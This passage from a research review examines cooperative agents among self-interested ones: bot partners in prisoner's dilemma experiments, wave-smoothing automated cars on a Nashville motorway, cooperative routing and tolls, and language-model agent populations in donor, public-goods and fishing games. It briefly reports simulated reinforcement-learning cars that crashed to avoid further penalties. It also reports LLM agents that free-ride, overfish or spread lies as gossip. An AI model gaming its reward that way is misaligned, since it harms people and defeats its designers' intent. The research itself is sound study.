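|---|---|---|
| **First partner was called a bot instead of a human** | 32% | 43% |
| **First partner played tit-for-tat instead of choosing at random** | 76% | 66% |
| **First partner always cooperated instead of choosing at random** | 65% | 62% |

Playing with a supposed bot made people less cooperative with the next person, however the bot had played. A cooperative first partner made people more cooperative in the next game, by about as much after a bot as after a human. People whose first partner had always defected began the second game normally but then cooperated less and less.

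The second experiment is more reliable than the first. In the first, people who had just played with a bot were more likely to suspect that their human partner was also a bot. Both partners had also come from the same condition, which could have magnified the effects. Harrell and Traeger paired people at random in the second experiment, and the difference in suspicion disappeared. They also found that people felt less empathy for a bot before play began, which accounted for part of the lower cooperation afterwards.

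Whether a cooperative bot helps other people therefore depends on whom it replaces. In the second experiment, our imaginary person would cooperate about 59% of the time after a tit-for-tat bot, compared with 50% after a human who had acted at random and 66% after a human who had played tit-for-tat. A machine could improve behaviour where people treat each other badly and slightly worsen it where they already cooperate.

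The benefits didn't last long. In the second experiment, the advantage from a tit-for-tat partner disappeared around the fifth round with the new person, and the advantage from a partner that always cooperated around the third. The later decline after a partner that always defected lasted to the end. If the same is true outside the laboratory, people would need to meet cooperative machines regularly to keep benefiting, while a few bad encounters could do more lasting harm.

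Mutzner and colleagues looked for a similar effect after their group project. Each participant made one choice in a prisoner's dilemma with someone described as another member of their group. People who had worked with a supposed AI cooperated about as often as those who hadn't. Two of the other three members had been human throughout, so participants had much less exposure to a machine than they would in ten rounds alone with a bot.

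### Choosing a machine and living with it

In the experiments on exploitation and spillover, researchers assigned the partners and ended the relationship after one session. Mutzner and colleagues' sessions took about 17 minutes on average, and Anwar and Georgalos's took less than 40. Fifty rounds in one sitting can show how people react to a sequence of moves, but not whether they get used to a machine they meet every day for a year. They might come to treat it more like a person, or learn how much they can take from it.

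Participants also didn't buy, configure or pay for a cooperative agent, so the agent had no owner who could watch the losses build up and switch it off. Some research comes closer by letting people choose their partners. Yasseri and colleagues describe experiments by McKee, Bai and Fiske (2024) in which people's preferences among artificial agents depended on the agents' performance and on how warm and competent they seemed. Choosing whether to continue with somebody else's agent is still different from choosing whether to let an agent give up one's own money.

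A field trial could offer agents to randomly chosen households and let the owners drop them at any time. It would need to run for months and record each owner's gains and losses, how neighbours responded, and who stopped using the agent. The trial could also show some owners how much their non-adopting neighbours had saved. Comparing dropout rates between these owners and the rest would show whether people judge an agent by what they earned before or by what their neighbours earn now. The models assume people compare themselves with their neighbours, but these experiments don't measure whether they do.

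## Cooperative vehicles among human drivers

The people in those experiments knew they were taking part. On a motorway near Nashville in November 2022, researchers put about 100 cooperative cars among thousands of ordinary commuters. A program set each car's speed to save fuel for the traffic behind it. Drivers can also cooperate by leaving the fastest route to others. The evidence on steady driving comes from a test track, the motorway and simulations, while the evidence on routes is mathematical.

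### How a steady car damps a wave

Dense traffic can jam without an accident or a narrowing of the road. One driver brakes slightly, the next reacts a moment late and brakes harder, and so on until somebody stops. Cars leave the front of the jam while others join the back, so the jam moves backwards along the road as a *stop-and-go wave*. These waves waste fuel because drivers repeatedly brake and then accelerate again.

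A car can damp the wave by driving at the average speed of the traffic ahead instead of copying every change in speed. Suppose the car in front alternates between 15 seconds at 12 metres per second and 15 seconds at 4. A car that holds a steady 8 covers the same distance every half minute, so the gap between them grows by 60 metres and then closes again. The drivers behind follow a car that never brakes, so the wave doesn't reach them.

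The steady car leaves a 60-metre gap ahead of it in heavy traffic, and it still arrives just as soon provided that nobody takes the gap. It is an unconditional cooperator because it leaves the gap to benefit whoever is behind.

### One car on a ring

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tried this on a circular, single-lane track 260 metres long. They copied the setup of Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues, whose drivers had produced waves on such a track with nothing in their way. Each run had 21 or 22 cars, so the one controlled car made up just under 5% of the traffic. The other drivers had instructions to close any gap that opened and not to pass. Waves appeared within one to three minutes, and then the control began:

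| Who set the steady speed | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Hard braking | Cars passing per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Program, using a speed chosen by an observer** | −81% | −43% | −99% | +14% |
| **Trained human driver** | −50% | −22% | −76% | +10% |
| **Program that estimated the speed itself** | −55% | −28% | −74% | −3% |

The figures cover all the cars on the track and compare the first period with waves to the best period with control, so they show what is possible rather than typical. The human driver's success means that smoothing a wave takes restraint more than computing power.

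The controlled car has to drive at the right speed, though. In the first run, the best speed was 7.5 metres per second. When the researchers raised it to 8, the controlled car kept catching up with the car ahead and had to brake, and the variation in speed more than doubled. At 6.5, slightly fewer cars got round per hour than when there were waves. Once the driver took back control, the waves returned.

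The fuel savings are more convincing than the gains in traffic flow. In the first run, more cars passed per hour after the control ended (2,133) than during its best period (2,085), so drivers may simply have been speeding up as the run went on.

The ring experiment also couldn't show whether a steady car loses time to its neighbours, which is what an owner would most want to know. Nobody could overtake, so every car completed its laps at the same average speed.

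### A hundred cars on a motorway

CIRCLES, a consortium of universities that worked with several carmakers, ran the motorway test. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the fleet of 97 Nissan Rogues and a few Toyotas and Cadillacs. A person steered each car while a program controlled its speed. In the Nissans, a small computer did this by electronically pressing the buttons of the ordinary *adaptive cruise control*, the system that holds a set speed or a set distance from the car ahead. A server sent the cars target speeds based on traffic data that were about three minutes old.

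In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) report that more than 80 cars used ordinary cruise control on Monday, for comparison, and that bad weather kept the fleet off the road on Tuesday. More than 80 cars ran the smoothing program on Wednesday, when the server was down for about ten minutes, and again on Thursday, when the server responded slowly or not at all. Friday was the only day the full fleet of 100 ran without a reported fault.

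The researchers had expected controlled cars to make up 1 to 3% of the traffic. A system of 276 roadside cameras recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning along 4.2 miles of road, and the fleet accounted for about 1% of the data.

Jang and colleagues found that cars close behind a controlled car varied less in speed and burned less fuel than cars further back. In slower traffic on Friday, a combined measure of the spread in speed and acceleration was 29% smaller within 300 metres of a controlled car than between 300 and 600 metres. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a Berkeley blog post about the test, reports energy savings of 15 to 20% around the controlled cars.

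That figure doesn't measure how much fuel the test saved. Jang and colleagues point out that nobody knows what the same traffic would have done without the fleet, and that traffic varies too much from day to day to compare one morning with another. Cars near a controlled car may also have been in a different lane or part of the jam from those further away. The comparison pools Wednesday to Friday, including the day when the server was failing.

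Another weakness of the fuel result is that it measures fuel burned per second, and cars close behind a controlled car also drove more slowly. A slower car can burn less fuel per second without burning less per mile.

Simulation avoids these problems because researchers can run the same traffic twice. In a simulation using real speed data from this motorway, controlling 4% of the cars raised fuel economy across all the cars by 9.1%. But the simulator had a single lane and modelled the human drivers with a formula, so this is a forecast that the road test hasn't confirmed.

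### One car and one wave

The clearest result from the road concerns one Toyota. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, followed it through a single wave in the third of four lanes on Wednesday morning. They measured how much speeds varied among cars up to 1,400 metres ahead of it, which it couldn't have affected, and among the cars behind:

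| Cars behind, up to a distance of | 200 m | 400 m | 600 m | 800 m | 1,000 m | 1,200 m | 1,400 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Change in speed variance** | −58% | −52% | −52% | −41% | −22% | −11% | +5% |

In the leftmost lane, which had no controlled car, the same wave passed through without weakening. This makes it more likely that the Toyota caused the difference, although one wave is a very small sample. According to the paper's introduction, the variance was halved over 1.4 kilometres behind the car, but the table shows no reduction over that distance.

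If the effect does last about 600 metres, roughly 3% of cars would need to be controlled to keep a whole motorway lane within reach of one, provided they were evenly spaced. This estimate assumes that congested traffic moves at 36 kilometres an hour and 1,800 cars pass per hour in each lane, so each kilometre of lane holds 50 cars and 600 metres hold 30. Chance would bunch some of the controlled cars together, so the real threshold for continuous smoothing would be higher. It would still be lower than most of the thresholds in the models of one-shot games, because drivers behind a steady car only have to follow it and don't have to decide to cooperate.

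*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses the camera data to construct more than 500,000 journeys through real waves and estimate how much pollution smoothing could prevent. The estimate does not measure what the 100 cars achieved.

### When other drivers take the gap

Stern and colleagues warn that on a road with several lanes, large gaps may lead other drivers to change lanes. A 60-metre gap in a slow lane, for example, could attract drivers from the next one.

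When a driver cuts in ahead of the controlled car, the car loses the space it needed to absorb the wave, so it has to brake, and so do the cars behind it. Lane changes are also a common cause of waves, according to Stern and colleagues, so a gap that attracts them could start the kind of wave it was meant to stop.

On the motorway, a close cut-in could also switch off the Toyota's controller, and the driver then had to restore a suitable gap by hand. The controller could engage only above 20 miles per hour, so in slow traffic the driver sometimes had to follow its commands manually, with help from a researcher in the passenger seat. An ordinary owner would not have that help and might not bother to follow the commands.

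Designers can limit the problem by keeping gaps small, but the cars then absorb less of each wave. Stern and colleagues' self-adjusting program began to catch up once the gap passed 7 metres. In the Nashville cars, the program couldn't set the cruise control more than 15 miles per hour below the car's own recent speed, a limit that Lee and colleagues explain partly by "social acceptability". Caltrans' *A Roadmap For Flow Smoothing Via Connected And Automated Vehicles (CAV) In California* likewise concludes that a good controller must balance keeping to the planned speed with not falling too far behind.

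The controlled car probably loses little time when other drivers cut in. If cars in each lane pass two seconds apart, each driver who cuts in delays it by about two seconds, and ten delay it by about 20. Everyone behind it in the lane loses the same amount of time. Being overtaken ten times may bother an owner more than the 20-second delay.

### What the owner of a steady car gains

In early simulations, Jang and colleagues rewarded the program for driving smoothly and saving the controlled car's own fuel. Some simulated cars opened huge gaps, and some crashed because crashing avoided further penalties. After a change to discourage extreme gaps, most versions still made fuel economy worse, and those that saved fuel for the controlled car didn't save any for the traffic as a whole.

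The researchers then rewarded the program based on the average fuel use of the controlled car and the 24 cars behind it. Fuel economy rose by 20% for the whole group and by 27% for the controlled car. Although trained to help the group, the program also did more for its owner than the earlier version had. The researchers had also given it more information and a longer horizon, so the new reward may not account for all of the improvement.

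Steady cars can enter more easily than most of the cases so far, because a steady car saves its owner fuel even if nobody else has one. In that simulation, it also saved the owner more than it saved the other drivers. By contrast, households that adopted the electricity agents could gain less than those that didn't.

Whether the fuel saved is worth the lost places in the queue depends on the journey. A commuter might drive 20 miles through stop-and-go traffic at 25 miles per gallon, pay $3.50 a gallon and value time at $20 an hour. A 9% rise in fuel economy would save this commuter about 23 cents, equivalent to about 40 seconds of time, or the delay from 20 cut-ins. The owner of an electric car would probably save less, since electric cars already recover some energy when they brake.

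The steady car may well be entry-resilient, but only by a margin of pennies, and the driver behind gets much of the same saving without buying anything. Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) describes the benefits as reaching all vehicles and suggests that one controlled car could influence up to 20 around it. Such widely shared benefits are a good argument for public funding, but they give individual drivers little reason to buy the car.

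The Nashville test couldn't show whether owners would keep using the system. The researchers recruited and trained 170 people to drive the cars, most of which went back to the manufacturer afterwards. None of these drivers had to decide whether to leave the system on in their everyday driving, such as when late for work.

### Choosing between two roads

Steady driving barely delays the controlled car, but taking a cooperative route can delay it much more. Suppose a large number of drivers each choose between two roads. Road A's travel time in hours equals the share of drivers who use it, so it takes no time when empty and 1 hour when everybody is on it. Road B always takes 1 hour.

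Drivers who look after themselves all take A, since it is never slower than B. Everyone then spends an hour on the road, and A's advantage is wasted. If a share α of drivers have cooperative navigation that sends them along B, they still need 1 hour, while the others need only 1 − α. The average is

α + (1 − α)²

| Share sent along B | Adopters' delay | Non-adopters' delay | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
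| **0%** | – | 1 | 1 |
| **10%** | 1 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| **20%** | 1 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| **50%** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| **80%** | 1 | 0.2 | 0.84 |

The average is lowest when half the drivers take B. Beyond that, the navigation would have to send some adopters back along A.

Adopters are no worse off than before, whatever share of drivers use the navigation, so it is entry-resilient. But they are never better off either, and all of the benefit goes to non-adopters. The more drivers adopt it, the more each adopter could gain by quitting.

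Under the replicator equation, adoption would therefore decline, but ever more slowly. An adopter could save 12 minutes by switching to A when adoption is at 20%, but only 3 minutes when it is at 5%. The fall from 10% to 5% would take almost twice as long as the fall from 20% to 10%. A small group of cooperative drivers might persist for years because its members would gain so little by leaving, but it wouldn't improve traffic much.

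Taking turns would share the benefit more fairly. If everyone used the navigation and it sent each driver along B every other day, everyone would average 0.75. If only 20% of drivers used it, adopters would average 0.95 and non-adopters 0.9. Both groups would gain, but adopters would gain only half as much.

### When the selfish drivers fill the space

The result changes if road B takes only half an hour. Selfish drivers then use road A only until it takes half an hour too, so half of them end up on each road and everyone's trip takes half an hour.

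If 20% of drivers install cooperative navigation and it sends them along B, some of the selfish drivers on B move to A and take the freed space. Half the traffic is still on each road, and journey times don't change. The same happens for any share of adopters, α, up to one half. Above that, no selfish drivers are left on B, so further adopters reduce traffic on A. At 60%, adopters' journeys still take 0.5, other drivers' take 0.4, and the average is 0.46.

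Adopters and non-adopters take the same time to travel until adoption passes the threshold, above which non-adopters are faster. Drivers therefore gain a reason to quit at exactly the share where the navigation starts to help, so voluntary adoption would tend to slip back to one half.

The same reasoning covers other delays on B:

| B's delay | Average when all are selfish | Average starts to fall when α exceeds | Best share on B | Average at that share | Adopters' delay compared with before |
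|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 0.44 | Same |
| **0.9** | 0.9 | 10% | 55% | 0.70 | Same |
| **1** | 1 | 0% | 50% | 0.75 | Same |
| **1.2** | 1 | 0% | 40% | 0.84 | 0.2 longer |

When B takes less than an hour, cooperative vehicles reduce the average delay only once their share exceeds the share of drivers who would take B anyway. Cooperation also achieves less where it needs more adopters. If B takes half an hour, the best division of drivers saves an eighth of the average delay, compared with a quarter if B takes an hour. When B takes longer than an hour, the first adopters help immediately, but their own trips get longer, so the navigation is no longer entry-resilient.

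Sharma and Williamson (2009), in *Stackelberg thresholds in network routing games or the value of altruism*, study how much traffic an administrator of any network must control to bring total delay below its level with selfish drivers alone, after everyone else has adjusted. In the two-road example, the threshold is 50% when B takes 0.5, and any amount above zero is enough when B takes 1. A city therefore can't apply the threshold for one pair of roads to another. It first needs to know how much selfish traffic already uses the road that should carry more.

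Reaching the best result takes more cooperation than making a small improvement. With B at 0.5, the first improvement comes just above 50%, but the best average needs 75%. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (2008) studies this higher threshold in games where each driver counts individually. For some kinds of delay, even drivers who are all altruists can get stuck in a suboptimal pattern, because no single driver can improve it by changing route. Cooperative navigation may therefore have to coordinate its users' routes as well as make them considerate.

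One large cooperator may be more effective than many small ones. *Unilateral Altruism in Network Routing Games with Atomic Players* (2011) models players who each control a substantial flow, and finds that altruism by just one of them can drastically improve the outcome. On the road, such a player might be a delivery company or a taxi fleet operator. It could also keep some of the benefit, because the vehicles it left on road A would travel faster. If a fleet made up 40% of the traffic in the first example and sent half its vehicles along B, the travel time on A would fall from 1 to 0.8, and the fleet's average would fall from 1 to 0.9. Everyone outside the fleet would still do better than the fleet's average, at 0.8.

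### Tolls, priority and rules

A toll can achieve the same result as cooperative navigation even if every driver is selfish. In the first example, suppose the toll on road A is worth half an hour of a driver's time. Selfish drivers use A until its delay plus the toll equals B's delay of 1 hour, which happens when half of them are on each road. The average delay is then 0.75 hours, the lowest possible.

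The toll alone, however, leaves drivers no better off than before. Those on B spend an hour, and those on A spend half an hour plus a toll worth another half hour. The whole gain goes to whoever collects the toll. If the operator shares the money equally among all drivers, each gets back the equivalent of a quarter of an hour, and everyone is better off. The idea is old, and *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) cites work on road tolls by Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten from 1956.

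A toll also removes the adopter's disadvantage, since people on A no longer do better than people on B, and it requires no minimum number of adopters. When B takes half an hour, a toll on A worth a quarter of an hour produces the best division of drivers immediately, whereas cooperative navigation would need three quarters of drivers to use it. In practice, though, drivers value time differently, so the same toll could push poorer drivers onto the slow road while richer ones pay to use the fast one.

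Priority rewards adopters with time instead of money. Suppose cooperative cars could use a bus lane on road B that cut their journey from 1 hour to 0.8 hours. Adoption would settle at 20%, because with fewer adopters road A would take longer than 0.8 hours and more people would want the navigation. Every journey would then take 0.8 hours. This assumes that the lane has room to spare and that the buses aren't delayed.

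A special lane would be a bad reward for steady cars on a motorway. They help the traffic behind them in their own lane, so moving them out of the ordinary lanes would remove most of the benefit. A lower toll or a cheaper licence would keep them in the ordinary lanes. Even a few cents per congested journey might cover what their owners lose when other drivers cut in.

Regulators could also turn adopted cars into planted ones by setting rules for adaptive cruise control. Many new cars already have it, but Lee and colleagues note that manufacturers design it mainly for safety and comfort, not overall traffic efficiency. Jang and colleagues add that ordinary cruise control can create stop-and-go waves, so more automated cars won't necessarily make traffic smoother. A rule requiring new systems to damp waves could bring the share of suitable cars past 3% without anyone having to persuade buyers,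 although owners could still switch to manual driving.

*Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2025) goes further and has a traffic authority control the connected cars directly. It treats traffic as a game between human drivers and controlled cars, in which the authority chooses how the controlled cars behave, taking the humans' reactions into account. That would take the choice away from owners, who would still be sitting in their cars while others cut in. A milder option is to give drivers speed advice through a roadside sign or a phone. The trained driver on the ring damped a wave by trying to hold a speed that someone else had worked out, so this advice could also help drivers whose cars have no automation, if enough of them followed it.

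## Populations of language-model agents

In the models described in earlier sections, a researcher listed the strategies and wrote the rule by which they spread. In newer experiments, language models supply the strategies. Researchers describe a game to a language model and often tell it what kind of player to be. The model then either chooses each move or writes a strategy that a program follows. Strategies spread when successful agents survive and advise new ones, or when simulated owners switch to a setup that earned another owner more.

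Using language models as players helps with one weakness of the theory, which is that its results depend on the strategies a theorist happened to think of. But it adds a new problem, because nobody knows exactly what makes a language model cooperate. These are all computer experiments in which every player is a model or a program that a model wrote, and the owners are imaginary.

### Ten generations of the donor game

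In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave 12 agents 10 units each and paired them at random in each of 12 rounds. One agent in each pair chose how many of its units to give away, and the other received double that amount. The same two agents never met again, so no donor could expect direct repayment. But donors saw how much their recipient had given in the previous round, how much the recipient of that gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

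The six richest agents survived each game. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game started again. This continued for ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes compare this to people replacing their agents when other people's agents do better.

Donations compound, so modest differences in generosity have large effects. If everyone always gives a fifth of what they have, agents finish with about 37 units on average. They finish with about 390 if everyone gives half, and 30,720 if everyone gives everything.

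Cooperation grew over the generations in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and declined in all five runs with GPT-4o. The three successful Claude runs began with average donations of 50 to 54%, and the other two with 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population will fail if its initial generosity is below some threshold. That is possible, but even if the starting level made no difference, the three successful runs would have the three highest starting donations one time in ten.

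Donors were then allowed to spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Average resources rose with Claude, fell sharply with Gemini and changed little with GPT-4o. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters, which wasted a lot of resources. Claude agents punished in only 0.06%, a handful of times in the whole experiment, so their gain came either from the threat of punishment or from better luck in these five runs.

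It isn't clear that selection caused the growth in cooperation. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If each model tends to revise strategies in one direction, cooperation could rise or fall even if the survivors were picked at random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that the design can't rule this out, so it adds a condition without selection to its own experiment.

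### Cooperative agents against an aggressive majority

All the agents in each of those runs used the same model and instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about entry. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) mixed agents with different instructions. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the tit-for-tat example (5, 3, 1 and 0). They collected 25 strategies of each kind and turned them into programs.

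Each population had 12 players, and every pair played 1,000 rounds. One player was then copied with probability proportional to its earnings, and the copy replaced a player picked at random. This continued until all the players had the same attitude. Neutral strategies behaved almost exactly like cooperative ones. Both usually began by cooperating and then played something close to tit-for-tat.

In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table shows how often aggression took over when eight of the 12 players started aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral. By chance alone, it would take over in 67% of runs. "Scenario" means the model first planned for a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation. "Self-critique" means it criticised and rewrote its first attempt. In the runs with mistakes, each move had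 a 10% chance of being reversed.

| | Plain request | Scenario | Self-critique | Plain request, mistakes | Scenario, mistakes | Self-critique, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT-4o** | 66% | 35% | 49% | 59% | 60% | 63% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 36% | 41% | 50% | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 12% | 32% | 59% | 60% | 64% | 62% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 24% | 65% | 56% | 61% | 77% | 73% |
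| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 36% | 60% | 62% | 63% | 70% | 66% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 22% | 46% | 28% | 52% | 66% | 60% |

In runs without mistakes, aggressive players never did better than chance and often did much worse. In the newer experiment, the two cooperative players took over in 18 to 47% of these runs, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

The payoffs that Zúñiga Bolívar reports also allow a test of entry, in which one owner switches to a cooperative agent while everyone else's stays aggressive. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a plain request, aggressive agents earn 1.00 a round from each other, while the lone cooperative agent earns 1.89. In nine of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, the cooperative agent earns at least as much as the aggressive agents earn from each other, so it is entry-resilient by this test. The three exceptions all involve Google's models.

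A lone tit-for-tat player can't successfully enter a population of constant defectors, but the aggressive strategies sometimes cooperated. Claude's aggressive strategies never cooperated with each other, but they did in about 30% of rounds with cooperative strategies. A cooperative agent could therefore earn something from them that they couldn't earn from one another. Long games also helped, because losing the first few rounds hardly matters in a match of 1,000. Entry would be harder for agents that meet only a few times.

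With ChatGPT-4o's plain strategies, a lone cooperative agent was at a disadvantage, earning 1.55 a round among aggressive agents that earned 1.81 from each other. The runs started with eight aggressive players and four others, a mix in which all three kinds earned about 1.94, so they began almost exactly at the tipping point. Aggression took over in 66% of the runs, about what chance would produce.

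Mistakes made aggression more likely to win in nearly every case. Willis and colleagues suggest that they disguise aggression, because a player can't tell whether a defection was deliberate. Their payoffs show that aggressive strategies still earned less than cooperative ones, but by a smaller margin. With ChatGPT-4o's scenario strategies, for example, a lone cooperative agent's advantage fell from 0.43 to 0.16 a round. With smaller differences in earnings, luck decides more of the runs, and luck favours whoever starts in the majority. Only three combinations ended clearly above 67%, all of them with Google's models. (Zúñiga Bolívar's text counts two, but the table of results contains three.)

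The differences between companies are hard to interpret. Each model in the newer study turned its own strategies into code, so a model that codes poorly could appear aggressive. The study also used only one set of strategies for each combination of model and prompt, and a new set might behave differently.

### Bigger groups favour selfish agents

Two players in a match can punish each other for defecting, but an agent in a large group may see only how many others cooperated, not which ones. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, using strategies generated by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half the strategies came from prompts asking for collective behaviour and half from prompts asking for selfish behaviour.

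They simulated 512 users who played in random groups of either four or 64. A user could learn which model and attitude somebody else had chosen and how much that person had earned, and was more likely to copy the choice if it had earned more. This is the comparison with a neighbour that drives imitation in the theory. After 2,000 generations, the populations looked like this:

| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
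|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods game** | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| **Collective-risk game** | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| **Shared resource** | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible result to 100% for the best. The public goods game doubled contributions and split the total equally among the group, so a contributor got back half of each unit in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64. Small groups also have a fair chance of containing only collective agents, which then do well enough that others copy them, much as clusters of tit-for-tat players do.

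Before adding imitation, Willis and colleagues varied the share of collective agents directly, using one model at a time. In the public goods game, welfare fell sharply for Claude and GPT once that share dropped to around 40%. In the collective-risk game, where half the group had to contribute, high welfare required about 40% collective agents with Claude, 45% with GPT and 50% with Gemini. These thresholds show how well a given mixture performs but not whether it would last, and the mixtures did not last in groups of 64.

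Zúñiga Bolívar notes that these results seem to conflict with the success of cooperation in pairs. The difference between the games largely explains this. A written version of tit-for-tat works well against one partner for 1,000 rounds, but it can't single out the defector among 63 anonymous partners.

### One different agent at a table of six

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) mixed different models in a group instead of different instructions. They used the collective-risk game from the Brussels delegation experiment, in which six players have to contribute a total of 120 units over ten rounds. They tested every pair of five models, giving one model one to five of the six seats and the other model the rest.

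One unreliable player could make an otherwise successful group fail. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed almost exactly 2 units each per round and never missed the target. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of the copies, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, which left the group two units short. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed slightly more than they needed to, so they could still reach the target when one player did this.

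One generous player could also help a failing group reach the target. Groups made up only of Qwen players almost never reached it, but five Qwen players usually did when Grok 4.20 joined them. Grok contributed far more than its fair share and often kept contributing after the group had reached the target. Every other model earned more than Grok when they played in the same group, and most contributed less when the group had more Grok players. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, contributed 10.5 units instead of about 20 when it played with five Grok players. Grok's owner would be in the same position as the owner of any machine that always contributes.

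Huynh and colleagues then used these payoffs to simulate which model would spread by imitation. In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same group, Qwen won, although it tended to contribute least. At a 90% risk of disaster, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixed between groups, Gemini won when the risk was 50% or 90%.

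The player who gives least always earns more than the others in the same group, but players in a more cooperative group may earn more still. Owners who compare earnings across groups can therefore see the benefit of cooperating, while those who look only at their own group see free-riders earning the most. Huynh and colleagues also cite an experiment from June 2026 in which prompts drifted into defection when individuals competed, but stayed cooperative when whole groups competed.

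### A greedy newcomer

The agents at these tables couldn't talk to each other. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which agents can. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. The fish that remain at the end of each month double, up to that limit, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. The agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then discuss it. Another version replaces the fish with pasture, and a third with clean water.

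Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents share the resource for three months. They then added a fifth, with instructions to maximise its own profit and no knowledge of what the others had worked out. The table compares these runs with ordinary ones:

| | No newcomer | Greedy newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs in which the resource lasted 12 months** | 53% | 33% |
| **Average survival in months** | 9.3 | 6.6 |
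| **Average total catch per agent** | 66 | 35 |
| **Equality (100 means equal catches)** | 94 | 72 |

The first row is weak evidence because it compares eight of 15 runs with five of 15, and chance alone would produce a gap that large almost half the time. The original communities were also fragile, since nearly half collapsed without any newcomer. The fall in the average catch is more striking, because agents in the invaded communities got only about half as much.

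The newcomer could also change its behavior. In one run it took a large catch in its first month, then took less after the others objected. Constant defectors in the theory never do this, but an agent that responds to conversation might. In GovSim more generally, communication reduced overuse of the resource by 21%.

Two other studies of shared resources varied how many agents started out altruistic. In one set of runs in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), where groups elected leaders, all of the mostly altruistic populations survived, as did 90% of the mostly competitive ones, a difference too small to mean much. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared altruistic, selfish and half-and-half populations. Among simple rule-based agents, the half-and-half populations usually did best in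 a rich environment, but among language-model agents they had no consistent advantage. With smaller models, populations that started out selfish often survived longer, while altruistic ones sometimes harvested so little that they starved.

### Gossip among self-interested agents

Agents that never meet the same partner twice need some way to learn about strangers. Vallinder and Hughes gave their agents that information, while in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) the agents supplied it themselves. After each donation decision, the recipient posted a public message about the donor, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Zhu, Lin and colleagues told every agent to pursue only its own long-term interest.

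Their mathematics predicts that such agents should defect if they know when the game will end, whether or not they gossip. If the game continues indefinitely, gossip can sustain cooperation as long as each agent values the next round at more than c/b of the current one. Without gossip, it can't. These were the shares of donors who cooperated in a game with no known end:

| | Without gossip | With gossip |
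|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat** | 0% | 94% |
| **GPT-4o Mini** | 36% | 99% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8% | 60% |
| **LLaMA 4 Maverick** | 0% | 94% |
| **Kimi-K2** | 0% | 73% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner** | 0% | 100% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0% | 69% |
| **o4-mini** | 0% | 98% |

Zhu and colleagues class the last four as reasoning models, and these followed the theory closely. They never cooperated without gossip, mostly defected if they knew when the game would end, and cooperated more when they had reason to value the future. Some of the chat models cooperated even when it didn't benefit them. A reasoning model may therefore be a better choice for an owner who worries about exploitation, but it will cooperate only where somebody has set up the right conditions.

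The scores show that each agent made only four donation decisions, although it believed the game would go on indefinitely. The experiment therefore shows that gossip can start cooperation, but not that gossip can maintain it for long.

Zhu and colleagues also tested two kinds of hostile newcomer. A single agent that always defected and never gossiped received less and less help as complaints about it accumulated. With most of the models, two agents that always defected, praised each other and lied about everyone else still earned less than the honest agents. The honest agents compared the gossip with their own experience and discounted some of the lies.

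All the messages went into a public record, so these agents largely avoided the disagreements that undermine cooperation in models of private reputation. Replacing the written messages with a 1 or 0 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents were told what the numbers meant. Even then, several models cooperated less than they did with written messages.

### Why the results vary so much

The wording of the instructions can matter more than the payoffs. In the game that Huynh and colleagues used, contributing is pointless when there is no risk of disaster, yet four of the five models still contributed. With neutral wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 still gave 18 of its 40 units. When the instructions added that only its own final payment mattered, it gave 0.3. Grok gave more than 36 under both wordings.

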